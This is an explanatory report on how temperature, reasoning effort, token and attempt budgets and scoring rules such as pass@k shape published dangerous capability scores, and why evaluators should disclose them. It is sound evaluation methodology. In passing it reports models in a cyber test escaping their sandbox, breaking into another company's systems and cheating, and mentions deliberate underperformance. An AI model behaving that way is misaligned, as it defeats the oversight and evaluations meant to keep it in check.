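# Disclosure of sampling settings and attempt budgets in dangerous capability results

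## What a dangerous capability score depends on

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or working for days without supervision. AI developers and government institutes run these tests and publish the scores, which serve as evidence of whether a model is safe to release. The score depends partly on the model and partly on the test conditions: how the evaluator sampled text from the model, how many attempts the model had, how long each attempt could last, and which attempts counted toward the score. Some published results state these conditions in full, but others omit most of them, so readers of those results cannot tell what a low score means.

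CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank, defines the dangerous capability question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or sometimes the model itself, to accomplish. Alignment tests instead check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, so a model that obediently helps a malicious user is dangerous without being misaligned.

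Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models, usually before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models that developers share with it, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the US government. METR, a non-profit, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can finish. Private firms such as Irregular also test models. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes Irregular's move from single cyber tasks to scenarios in which a model must chain many steps.

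Developers mostly publish their evaluation results in model reports, which many of them call system cards or model cards. Institutes and outside testers also publish their own papers and blog posts. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found little consistency in the detail that model reports give in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

### From a model call to a published number

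AISI's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for building evaluations, divides a test into a dataset of problems, a solver that produces answers and a scorer that marks them. Most of the settings that matter are in the solver. To see where each one applies, suppose an evaluator sets up a small simulated network and hides a random string, called the flag, somewhere in it that only someone with the right skills would find. Security trainers call this a capture-the-flag exercise. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that the model either captures the flag or does not. Software can therefore do the marking, which is why evaluators like the format.

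The test begins with a call to the model, in which the evaluator's software sends the task description. The model replies in tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, each about a short word or part of one. For each next token, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one. The temperature setting makes this draw more or less random, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers or acts. Evaluators may also cap this reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of how scores respond to larger budgets, allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

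So far the model has only produced text. To act on the simulated network it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on an isolated machine, adds the output to the transcript and calls the model again. A model that acts through tools over many steps is an agent, and each cycle is a turn. The evaluator has to choose the tools, the wording of the instructions and, less obviously, how the scaffold handles memory. A long transcript eventually exceeds what the model can read at once, so McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary once the transcript passed 130,000 tokens. Without a method like this, a large budget may help little, because the agent cannot carry its work forward.

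A run is one independent attempt, from a fresh start until the agent finishes or hits a limit. Evaluators using AISI's Inspect can cap a run's messages, tokens, turns, time or cost. The token budget is the most tokens an agent may use in one run, and its meaning depends on which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues counted input, output and reasoning tokens together. Because an agent typically rereads its transcript on every turn, total tokens grow much faster than output tokens, so a budget of one million total tokens is a good deal tighter than one million output tokens.

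The agent submits a candidate flag, and the checker compares it with the hidden string. The evaluator decides how many submissions a run may contain and whether to tell the agent when one is wrong. A model report that says "three attempts" without further explanation could mean three submissions within one run or three separate runs. In one of AISI's sample tasks for Inspect, a setting named "attempts" has the value 3, which means three submissions within one run. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, each of which was a separate run.

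Each token is drawn partly at random, so a single run is weak evidence of what a model can do, and evaluators repeat the task. The attempt budget is the number of runs per task and the number of submissions allowed per run. Suppose the invented task gets ten runs, each allowing up to three submissions and two million tokens. The simulated network crashes at the start of one run. The model captures the flag on its first submission in two runs and on its second in another. In one run it uses all three submissions on wrong answers, and in the other five it is still working when it reaches the token limit. The evaluator then has to calculate a score from these results.

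| Counting rule | Score on the same ten runs |
|---|---|
| Every run counts, and the crash is a failure | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| The crash drops out | 3 of 9, or 33% |
| The crash drops out, and only a run's first submission counts | 2 of 9, or 22% |
| The task counts as solved if any run solved it | 1 of 1, or 100% |

An evaluator could defend any of these. The first three rows are estimates of pass@1, the chance that a single run solves the task, under different rules. The last row is an example of pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs solves it. A full evaluation averages over dozens of tasks, and the model report may include only a single percentage.

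Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance in a test. It covers the prompts, the tools, the scaffold and sometimes extra training on similar tasks. How much effort is enough depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation when the imagined attacker is unsophisticated, but in the most demanding cases they want evaluators to keep revising prompts, scaffolds and training until the returns diminish. Token and attempt budgets should also count as part of elicitation, because a well-designed scaffold cannot help an agent that has to stop too early.

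### What people use the score for

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is called a rule-out claim. Early thinking about safety cases, the structured arguments a developer would use to justify releasing a model, relied mostly on claims of this kind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would use "inability arguments", which hold that a system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds.

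Goemans and colleagues set out what such an argument needs in the cyber domain. It starts from a risk model, for example that an AI system might let a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer then picks proxy tasks, such as a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and measures how apprentices score on them. If the AI model, or a novice using it, scores lower, the developer concludes that the risk is absent. This conclusion holds only if the evaluation did not under-elicit the model. Goemans and colleagues split that premise into two parts, that the evaluators tried hard enough and that the model did not deliberately underperform. An evaluation with a tight token budget fails the first part even if the model does its best.

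The same score can support the opposite finding, that the model has reached a threshold and needs stronger safeguards. It can also be used to compare two models, or this year's with last year's. A comparison can still be valid if both sides share a poor setting, but this is not assured, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually pull further ahead at large budgets. A comparison also needs enough runs. The later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and The Decoder gives 3 of 10 for an earlier version. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size with ten runs each, since a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) gives a p-value of about 0.37.

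### Why a tight budget misleads in one direction

Rule-out claims and threshold findings do not suffer equally from a small budget. Let $s(B)$ be the share of runs that solve the task within $B$ tokens, with every other setting fixed, and count a run as solved once any of its submissions is correct. A run that succeeds within two million tokens has also succeeded within ten million, so $s(B)$ can only stay level or rise as $B$ grows. Now suppose the threshold for concern is $\theta$, the test allowed $B$ tokens, and a real attacker could afford a larger amount $B^*$. Then

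$$s(B) \ge \theta \;\Rightarrow\; s(B^*) \ge \theta,$$

while $s(B) < \theta$ leaves $s(B^*)$ open.

In the invented log, excluding the crash, three of nine runs succeeded and five were still working at the limit. With more tokens, anywhere from none to all of those five might have succeeded, so the success rate could be anywhere from 33% (3 of 9) to 89% (8 of 9). If the threshold was 50%, the published 33% would look comfortably below it, but would not show whether the rate would stay below it with more tokens.

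AISI and Irregular raised this worry about real tests in March 2026. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a risk threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published that July, reports a similar effect in actual tests. No model completed a simulated attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours until its budget reached at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded zero completions for every model, from the weakest to the strongest.

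The inequality applies to successes that are real and that the evaluator counts as they happen. If only the last submission counts, more budget can lower a score, because an agent may find the right answer and then abandon it. McFadyen and colleagues saw this on a set of medical questions. Lucky successes can also mislead, and for part of their analysis they credited a model with a task only if it solved the task in at least two independent runs. A success can also come from cheating. CSIS recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into another company's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A high score from such a run would be evidence of a different dangerous capability from the one the task was built to measure.

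A high score can also be weak evidence of a dangerous skill, because the test may be easier than the real work. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of good reporting, a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. Since the test is easier than real laboratory work, a model score below 60% is strong evidence that the dangerous skill is absent. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the skill is present, and calls for more testing. So success under a tight budget shows that the model can do the test task, but showing that it could cause real harm takes separate evidence. A tight budget also undermines the stronger inference in this example, that the skill is absent, because the model might have passed with a larger budget.

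### Stating a setting and choosing it well

McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a model report could fully satisfy it while describing badly flawed tests. Even then, readers can take into account any flaws that the evaluator states.

For example, AISI published an estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in May 2026. If a task resembled those in AISI's cyber suite and took human experts 16 minutes, the model's expected success rate was 80%, in AISI's own test setup and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each task. AISI added that this budget understates what frontier models can do. Readers may disagree with the choice of 2.5 million tokens, but the full statement makes clear that 16 minutes is not a ceiling. The disclosure tells them that the estimate is too low, but not by how much. Finding that out requires rerunning the test with more tokens,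 which AISI later did for its cyber suite. One recent model's figure rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours at 50 million.

None of this is possible if the report omits the budget. Suppose two model reports each give a score of 33% on the invented task. In one, the evaluator cut off five of nine runs at two million tokens. In the other, the evaluator allowed 50 million, and every failed run ended with the agent giving up or using its last submission. The first result mostly reflects the test's token limit, while the second is decent evidence of a limit in the model, at least with that scaffold. A reader who sees only the percentages will treat the two results as equivalent.

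## Temperature, reasoning effort and other sampling settings

The probabilities from which software draws each token start out as scores, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. Temperature, written $T$, enters when the scores become probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

If a vocabulary has two tokens, with scores 2 and 0, the less likely token has probability $1/(1+e^2)$, or 11.9%, at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ the gap between the scaled scores doubles from 2 to 4, and the probability falls to 1.8%. At $T=2$ it rises to 26.9%. The model computes the same scores in all three cases. The formula is undefined at $T=0$ because it would require dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, that software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually picks the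 highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

Top-p limits which tokens can be sampled. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With a top-p of 0.9 and $T=1$, the likelier token in the example has a probability of 88.1%, which is below the required 90%, so both tokens are kept. At $T=0.5$ its probability is 98.2%, so only that token is kept and the other token's probability drops from 1.8% to zero. A reader who knows the temperature but not the top-p therefore can't work out the probabilities.

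An unlikely token may change only the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent it can change which command the agent runs, and with it the rest of the run. Suppose an agent must choose between two tokens at 20 points in a run. Each time, the right token has a score of 2, and the other has a score of 0 and ruins the run. The agent makes all 20 choices correctly 8% of the time at $T=1$ and 70% of the time at $T=0.5$. Real agents often notice a mistake and recover, so the true effect is probably much smaller. Lowering the temperature can also make success less likely. If the run depends on a single choice and the model gives the right token the lower of the two scores, the agent succeeds 11.9% of the time at $T=1$ and 1.8% of the time at $T=0.5$.

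### Temperature and the number of attempts

Researchers have long observed that a low temperature tends to work better for a single attempt and a higher one for many attempts. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. One model in that paper did best at a temperature near 0.2 on pass@1 (one attempt) and near 0.8 on pass@100 (at least one success in 100 attempts).

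Jeong shows that the best temperature for any single task does not depend on the number of independent attempts, because raising the chance that one attempt succeeds also raises the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with the number of attempts only because the benchmark mixes tasks that respond to temperature in different ways. The usual explanation, that variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed, is therefore incomplete.

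Jeong gives an example in which half the tasks are easy and half are hard. As the temperature goes from 0 to 1, the success rate per attempt falls from 60% to 30% on the easy tasks and rises from 25% to 40% on the hard ones. With one attempt, the losses on easy tasks outweigh the gains on hard tasks, so the best temperature is 0. With more attempts, the model will solve most of the easy tasks anyway, so the best temperature depends mostly on the hard tasks. It rises to 0.54 for five attempts and 0.67 for ten. The gain is modest, though; with five attempts, the score is 87.6% at temperature 0 and 90.5% at 0.54.

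The pattern doesn't always hold. Jeong also constructs a mix of tasks where the best temperature falls from 1 towards 0.42 as the number of attempts increases. Both examples are theoretical and involve no language model.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured the effect of temperature on four open models with up to 20 billion parameters. The study used coding, mathematics and social reasoning questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question had a single best temperature. On some questions the greedy answer (the one given at temperature zero) was right, so the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. On others the greedy answer was wrong, and the model needed some randomness to succeed at all. If greedy decoding were perfectly deterministic, a hundred attempts at one of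 these questions would all give the same wrong answer.

Orly and colleagues then calculated the best mix of temperatures for each number of attempts. This mix beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature for each number of attempts. An evaluator who picks a temperature for pass@1 and then reports pass@10 from the same runs may therefore understate the model's capability somewhat, but this evidence doesn't suggest a huge error.

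Results on reasoning models are mixed. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for versions of the Qwen3 models that store each weight in 2 bits. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 60.6% at temperature 0 and 65.0% at 0.6. It also repeated itself more at temperature 0, where 26.2% of its answers ran into the length limit, compared with 13.2% at 0.6. So temperature can change how often a model runs out of tokens, as well as which answers it gives. The 8-billion-parameter version got stuck in loops at both temperatures and scored about 16–17% at each.

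In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% on mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 60.0% at temperature 0.6. The test had only 60 problems, so each score has a standard error of roughly 6 points and the gap could easily be chance.

The 2026 measurements all come from fairly small open models answering self-contained questions. They are weak evidence about a frontier agent that works on a simulated network for millions of tokens. Temperature could matter more for such an agent because errors compound, or less because it has time to correct them.

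### Reasoning effort and thinking limits

Reasoning effort directly changes how much work the model does, unlike temperature. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation for its Claude models lists five levels as of November 2026: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The level affects all the tokens the model produces, including its tool calls. At lower levels the model tends to make fewer tool calls and may skip thinking on simple problems. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts the low level makes the model more likely to stop early or skip a check. If that happened on a long cyber task, the setting would have lowered the score.

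Anthropic describes effort as a behavioral signal rather than a strict token budget, so two runs at the same level can use very different numbers of tokens. A separate setting, the maximum number of output tokens, strictly limits the thinking and reply combined in a single call. If effort is high and this limit is low, the model can be cut off in the middle of its reasoning. For Claude Opus 5 at the top two effort levels, Anthropic suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

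Evaluators have to choose both a reasoning effort level and a limit on reasoning tokens. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues set effort to xhigh for Anthropic's models and high for OpenAI's. They limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, reportedly peaks there. That limit may not be the best one for other kinds of work.

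The highest effort setting may not produce a model's best score on every task. Anthropic recommends max effort for measuring the ceiling of Claude Fable 5.2, but it also says that gains above high are uneven and that max can lead Claude Opus 4.7 to overthink some tasks. It advises developers to test several levels on each new model. An evaluator who needs a model's upper limit for a rule-out claim could do the same and publish the score at each level. Anthropic gives no scores with this guidance, so it doesn't show how much the effort level changes results on a dangerous capability test.

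Reasoning effort levels aren't comparable across models either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking at a given level than Claude Sonnet 5, and there is even less reason to expect "high" to mean the same amount of thinking in Anthropic's models as in OpenAI's.

### Which models still accept a temperature

Effort may now matter more than temperature because users can no longer change the temperature on some frontier models. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries, gives a temperature range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1.0. In August 2025, Anthropic told users of Claude Opus 4.1 in its *Release Notes* to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. With Claude Opus 4.7, a request that set the temperature could fail with the error "temperature is deprecated for this model," which a user quoted in the bug report *Opus 4.7 not functioning on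 Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

Later models have similar restrictions, according to the documentation of companies that pass requests on to them. LiteLLM warns that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. OpenRouter lists temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps a fixed number of candidate tokens) as removed from Claude Sonnet 5. If a user sends one of these settings through OpenRouter, the request succeeds but the setting has no effect.

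That silent success is worse for disclosure than an error, because an evaluator could ask for temperature 0, see no warning and report temperature 0 in good faith. Bugs can have the same effect. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes one in Agno's software for building agents. The code treated an explicit 0 as if the user had left the setting blank, so Claude ran at its default temperature, near 1.0. A careful evaluator would report the setting the model actually used, which may mean checking the software between the evaluator and the model.

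These restrictions are Anthropic's, and other developers make their own rules. If a developer tests a model internally at a temperature of 0.7 but sells access only at the default, customers can't repeat the test at 0.7, even if the developer discloses that setting.

### What "default" leaves open

Some evaluators report that they used the default settings. For example, *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the cyber chapter in the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, lists the settings for the benchmark tests as no thinking and default effort, temperature and top-p, plus a tool that let the model reason between steps. This is more useful than reporting nothing, but readers still have to find out what the defaults were.

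Most Claude models default to high effort, but Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a tester who reruns an old script on the new model without setting the effort lowers it by one level. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says the new model also tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. A comparison at default settings therefore combines a lower effort level, which reduces thinking, with a model that tends to think more at each level. Setting both models to high removes the first difference but still doesn't hold the amount of thinking constant.

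Default effort levels also differ between products, so "Claude Opus 4.7 at default effort" can refer to at least two settings. When Anthropic launched the model, it raised the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, to xhigh. The default through the API, the interface programmers use, was high.

Some settings become unavailable. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests that turn thinking off, so nobody outside Anthropic can run it with the no-thinking setup from the Mythos Preview tests. It also rejects a fixed thinking budget, as does Claude Fable 5.1 according to Anthropic's migration guide. A tester trying to reproduce McFadyen and colleagues' 16,000-token reasoning limit could only limit total output, which is a different restriction.

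An evaluator can remove most of this ambiguity in one sentence by giving the actual values, the exact model version, the product and the date.

### Why temperature zero doesn't repeat a run

The same request often produces different replies even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 gave different outputs about a quarter of the time with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and less than a tenth of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic's *Glossary* has a similar warning for Claude, covering both Anthropic's own service and cloud providers.

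The cause is mostly rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it rounds 1004 back to 1000 twice and ends with 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions, and several things the user never sees can alter their order.

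One of these is batching. Servers process requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up the sums. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that nearly all model services give varying outputs mainly because the batch size changes with the load on the server.

Caching is another possible source of variation in a model's output. Servers often store their work on a piece of text and reuse it when the same text comes back, as an agent's transcript does on every turn. The experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran one request at a time, which rules out any effect from other users' requests, but reusing cached work could still change the output.

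Hardware and number format also affect results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on four open models. Token probabilities were at least four times as unstable in BF16, which keeps fewer digits.

These shifts are usually tiny, and under greedy decoding they change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. A rounding error can change which token is chosen if the top two scores are 2.000 and 1.999, but not if they are 2 and 0. A long agent run contains many tokens, so some near ties are likely, and a single changed token can alter the rest of the run. The simulated network also adds variation, since a command may time out in one run and finish in the next.

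The effect on scores is less clear. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise significantly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but has a negligible effect on those with probabilities near 0 or 1. The noise was similar across models, so benchmark gaps between models more likely come from the models themselves. But *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Both findings can be right, because random noise tends to average out over many runs, while a change of software can push every run in the same direction.

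An outsider who knows every setting still shouldn't expect to reproduce the transcript of an agent's run, but can hope to match the success rate within sampling error. Suppose the original test succeeded in 30 of 100 runs, and someone repeats it with another 100 runs. If nothing else has changed, the two rates should fall within about 13 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. With ten runs each, the margin grows to roughly 40 points, and almost any result would count as a match. If the gap is larger than the margin, the model, the settings or the software that served the model probably differed.

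## Turning many attempts into one score: pass@1, pass@k and best-of-n

If the crash counts as a failure, the invented flag-finding task had 3 successes in ten runs, which can be scored as 30%, 92%, 100% or under 1%. All four scores are correct, but they measure different things about the model.

Let $p$ be the model's true pass@1 on a task, with every setting fixed. Over $k$ independent runs, pass@k (at least one success) and pass^k (read "pass hat k", the chance that every run succeeds) are then:

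$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

With $p$ at 30%, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) is 83%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.2%. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent has to be reliable. Programmers were already using pass@k, which suits tasks where a test can pick out a working version. Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents under production-like stress, notes that real runs often aren't.

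Best-of-n and majority vote also use several runs, but only a single final answer is scored. In best-of-n, the model makes $n$ attempts and a selector picks one. The selector might be a program, a person or the model itself. Majority vote uses the most common final answer.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

The evaluator can't observe $p$ directly, only $c$ successes in $n$ runs. Putting $c/n$ into the formulas in place of $p$ underestimates pass@k on average, as the Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), showed. Suppose $p$ is 50%, so the true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator makes two runs. The estimate is 0% if neither run succeeds (a 25% chance), 75% if one succeeds (a 50% chance) and 100% if both do (a 25% chance). The average estimate is therefore 62.5%, below the true 75%.

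The paper's alternative is to count groups of runs. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ recorded runs, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those groups contain nothing but failures. The estimate is the share of groups with at least one success:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

In the two-run example this gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75% when weighted by their probabilities. The corresponding estimate for pass^k is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

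For the flag task, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. Of the 120 ways to pick three runs, only one contains all three successes.

| Score, from 3 successes in 10 runs | Counting groups | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| pass@5 | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| pass@10 | 100% | 97.2% |
| pass^3 | 0.8% (1 in 120) | 2.7% |

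The pass@10 estimate is 100% because there is only one way to pick ten runs out of ten, and that set includes a success. A model that fails 70% of the time could still fail ten times in a row. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for a single task can only be 0% or 100%. It is right on average but nearly useless for one task, which is a good reason to make many more runs than the $k$ in the published score.

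For pass^k, the shortcut errs in the other direction, giving estimates that are too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, uses a plug-in estimate of pass^20. This normally means raising the observed success rate to the power of 20, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts contributes 0.95^20, or 36%. Counting the groups of 20 attempts that all succeeded would give that task zero. The study's reliability figures may therefore be slightly too high.

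### Why pass@1 doesn't determine pass@k

On a single task, $p$ determines pass@k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) calls it "rather pointless" to report pass@k for a dataset with only one problem. A benchmark's pass@k, however, is the average of separate curves for its many problems.

Suppose two models each score 30% on pass@1. One has a 30% chance on every task, so its pass@10 is 97%. The other always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 is still 30%. In general, a model with a pass@1 of $m$ can have a pass@k anywhere from $m$ to $1-(1-m)^k$, depending on how its successes are spread over the tasks. Temperature can change that spread, which is one reason it affects pass@1 and pass@k differently.

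Estimating pass@1 from pass@k is just as imprecise. If a model report shows that a model solved half of its tasks at least once in ten runs, the true pass@1 could be anywhere from 7% to 50%, even without sampling error.

Real agents lie between the extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.3%. If it had that same chance on every task, its pass^20, the chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts, would be about 0.002%. The measured value was 46.9%, so the model must have solved a large share of the tasks nearly every time. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, the highest of any model, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. Which model looks most capable therefore depends on the score used, and Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20.

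Reporting both pass@k and pass^k, the share of tasks solved on all k attempts, shows how consistently an agent succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, reports a pass^3 of 0.312 and a pass@3 of 0.542 for GLM-5.3-Flash on one group of 48 tasks. So the agent solved 15 tasks on all three attempts, 11 on one or two, and 22 on none, which puts its pass@1 between 39% and 47%. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's two scores were equal, so it solved each task either every time or never. More runs of the same kind would probably have added little to its pass@k there, although three attempts per task can't rule out a small chance of success on the tasks it failed.

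If an evaluator publishes $c$ and $n$ for every task, readers can compute pass@k and pass^k for any $k$ up to $n$, including values the evaluator didn't consider.

### What a selector or a vote adds

The best-of-n score is pass@n times $h$, the chance that the selector picks a correct attempt when at least one exists. A perfect checker has $h=1$, so the score equals pass@n. If pass@10 is 97% and $h=0.6$, the score falls to 58%. A selector that picks at random reduces the score to pass@1.

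A majority vote needs no checker, but it can lower a weak model's score. Suppose a question has one right answer and one popular wrong answer. If the model is right 60% of the time, a vote among three runs is right 65% of the time, and a vote among 64 is right about 95% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 5%. Voting works far better when wrong answers rarely match, as when the answer is a long random flag. If each run has a 30% chance of finding the flag, at least two of ten runs will find it 85% of the time. Those runs would give the same answer, while the failed runs would all give different ones.

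Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) shows how much voting can change a comparison. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Grok 3 Beta scored 77.3% with a single attempt and 93.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. OpenAI's o3 scored 88.9% with a single attempt. Grok is well behind o3 when both get one attempt, and it moves ahead if its majority vote is compared with o3's single attempt, which isn't a fair comparison. On GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, voting added only 4.4 points to Grok's score.

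According to the same card, Google's Gemini scores are pass@1 unless otherwise indicated. For SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the card reports that Google's scaffold samples several attempts and has the model re-score them using its own judgement, which is best-of-n with the model as selector. This may be a reasonable way to use the model, but a reader who saw only "pass@1" would assume one attempt per problem.

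Epoch AI, a research organisation, reran GPQA to check whether developers had inflated their scores by voting, and found no significant difference between its scores and theirs. For GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. This is evidence against large inflation, but Epoch's scores had standard errors of about 2 to 3 points, so the check could easily have missed a gain the size of Grok's 4.4 points.

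### What zero successes prove

Rule-out claims often rest on tasks that the model never solved. Suppose it fails all of $n$ independent runs. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten runs, the bound is 26%. A model that solves the task one time in twenty would fail all ten runs 60% of the time, so an evaluator who sees no successes in ten runs has learned little about whether the model succeeds at that rate.

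The bound on pass@k is worse. If the true rate could be as high as $p_{\max}$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ fresh runs could be as high as $1-0.05^{k/n}$. When $k$ equals $n$, this is 95%, whatever $n$ is. An evaluator who fails all ten attempts therefore can't rule out, at the usual confidence level, that an attacker who tries ten times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

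| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on pass@1 | Upper bound on pass@10 | Chance of this result if $p$ is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | 60% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | under 0.001% |

To get the upper bound on an attacker's chance of success below 10%, the evaluator needs roughly 28 times as many runs as the attacker will make. That many runs are affordable for a short question but very expensive for an agent that works for hours.

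Google's card reports 11 tests of situational awareness, meaning whether the model can reason about itself as an agent in its own software environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes on 8 of them across 50 trials. Each of those eight results puts an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate. If the 50 trials apply to each test, pooling the eight gives 400 failures and a bound of 0.75% on their average success rate. The pooled figure better summarizes the model's general ability at such tests, but a single test could still have a true rate near 5.8% if the other seven had rates near zero.

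The card also reports that the model "solves" 2 of the 11 tests, although it succeeded at least once on 3 of them. Unless the two counts come from different versions of the tests, Google's rule for "solved" must be stricter than one success in 50.

### Google DeepMind's recalculated score

The largest published score change from a counting rule alone seems to be in a Google DeepMind result. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, from AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to give the model several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72.

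DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks from METR that each take a skilled human several hours. It left out two tasks that need internet access. RE-Bench scores each result on a scale where 1 matches a good human-written solution, rather than as a simple pass or fail, so the equivalent of pass@k is the best score among $k$ runs.

Google's card of May 9, 2025 confirms the later figure, an average normalised score of 0.73 for an earlier version of the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. The card states that DeepMind corrected the chart and the headline result, "recalculated using METR's methodology", which divides a total time budget among several runs and keeps the best. It doesn't print the old score next to the new one or give the number of attempts behind 0.73. The old score of 0.15 and the explanation that extra attempts caused the change both come from AI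 Lab Watch.

Other parts of the card don't match the new number. The card still says that the model achieves roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, which fits the old score, and that it is unlikely to speed up AI research much, "given Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's poor median performance". The new score appears beside DeepMind's conclusion that the model hadn't reached either of its thresholds for AI research. A median over single runs can stay poor while the best of several runs is good. But the card doesn't give a RE-Bench score that would have changed the conclusion, so readers can't tell how much closer 0.73 is to either threshold than 0.15 was.

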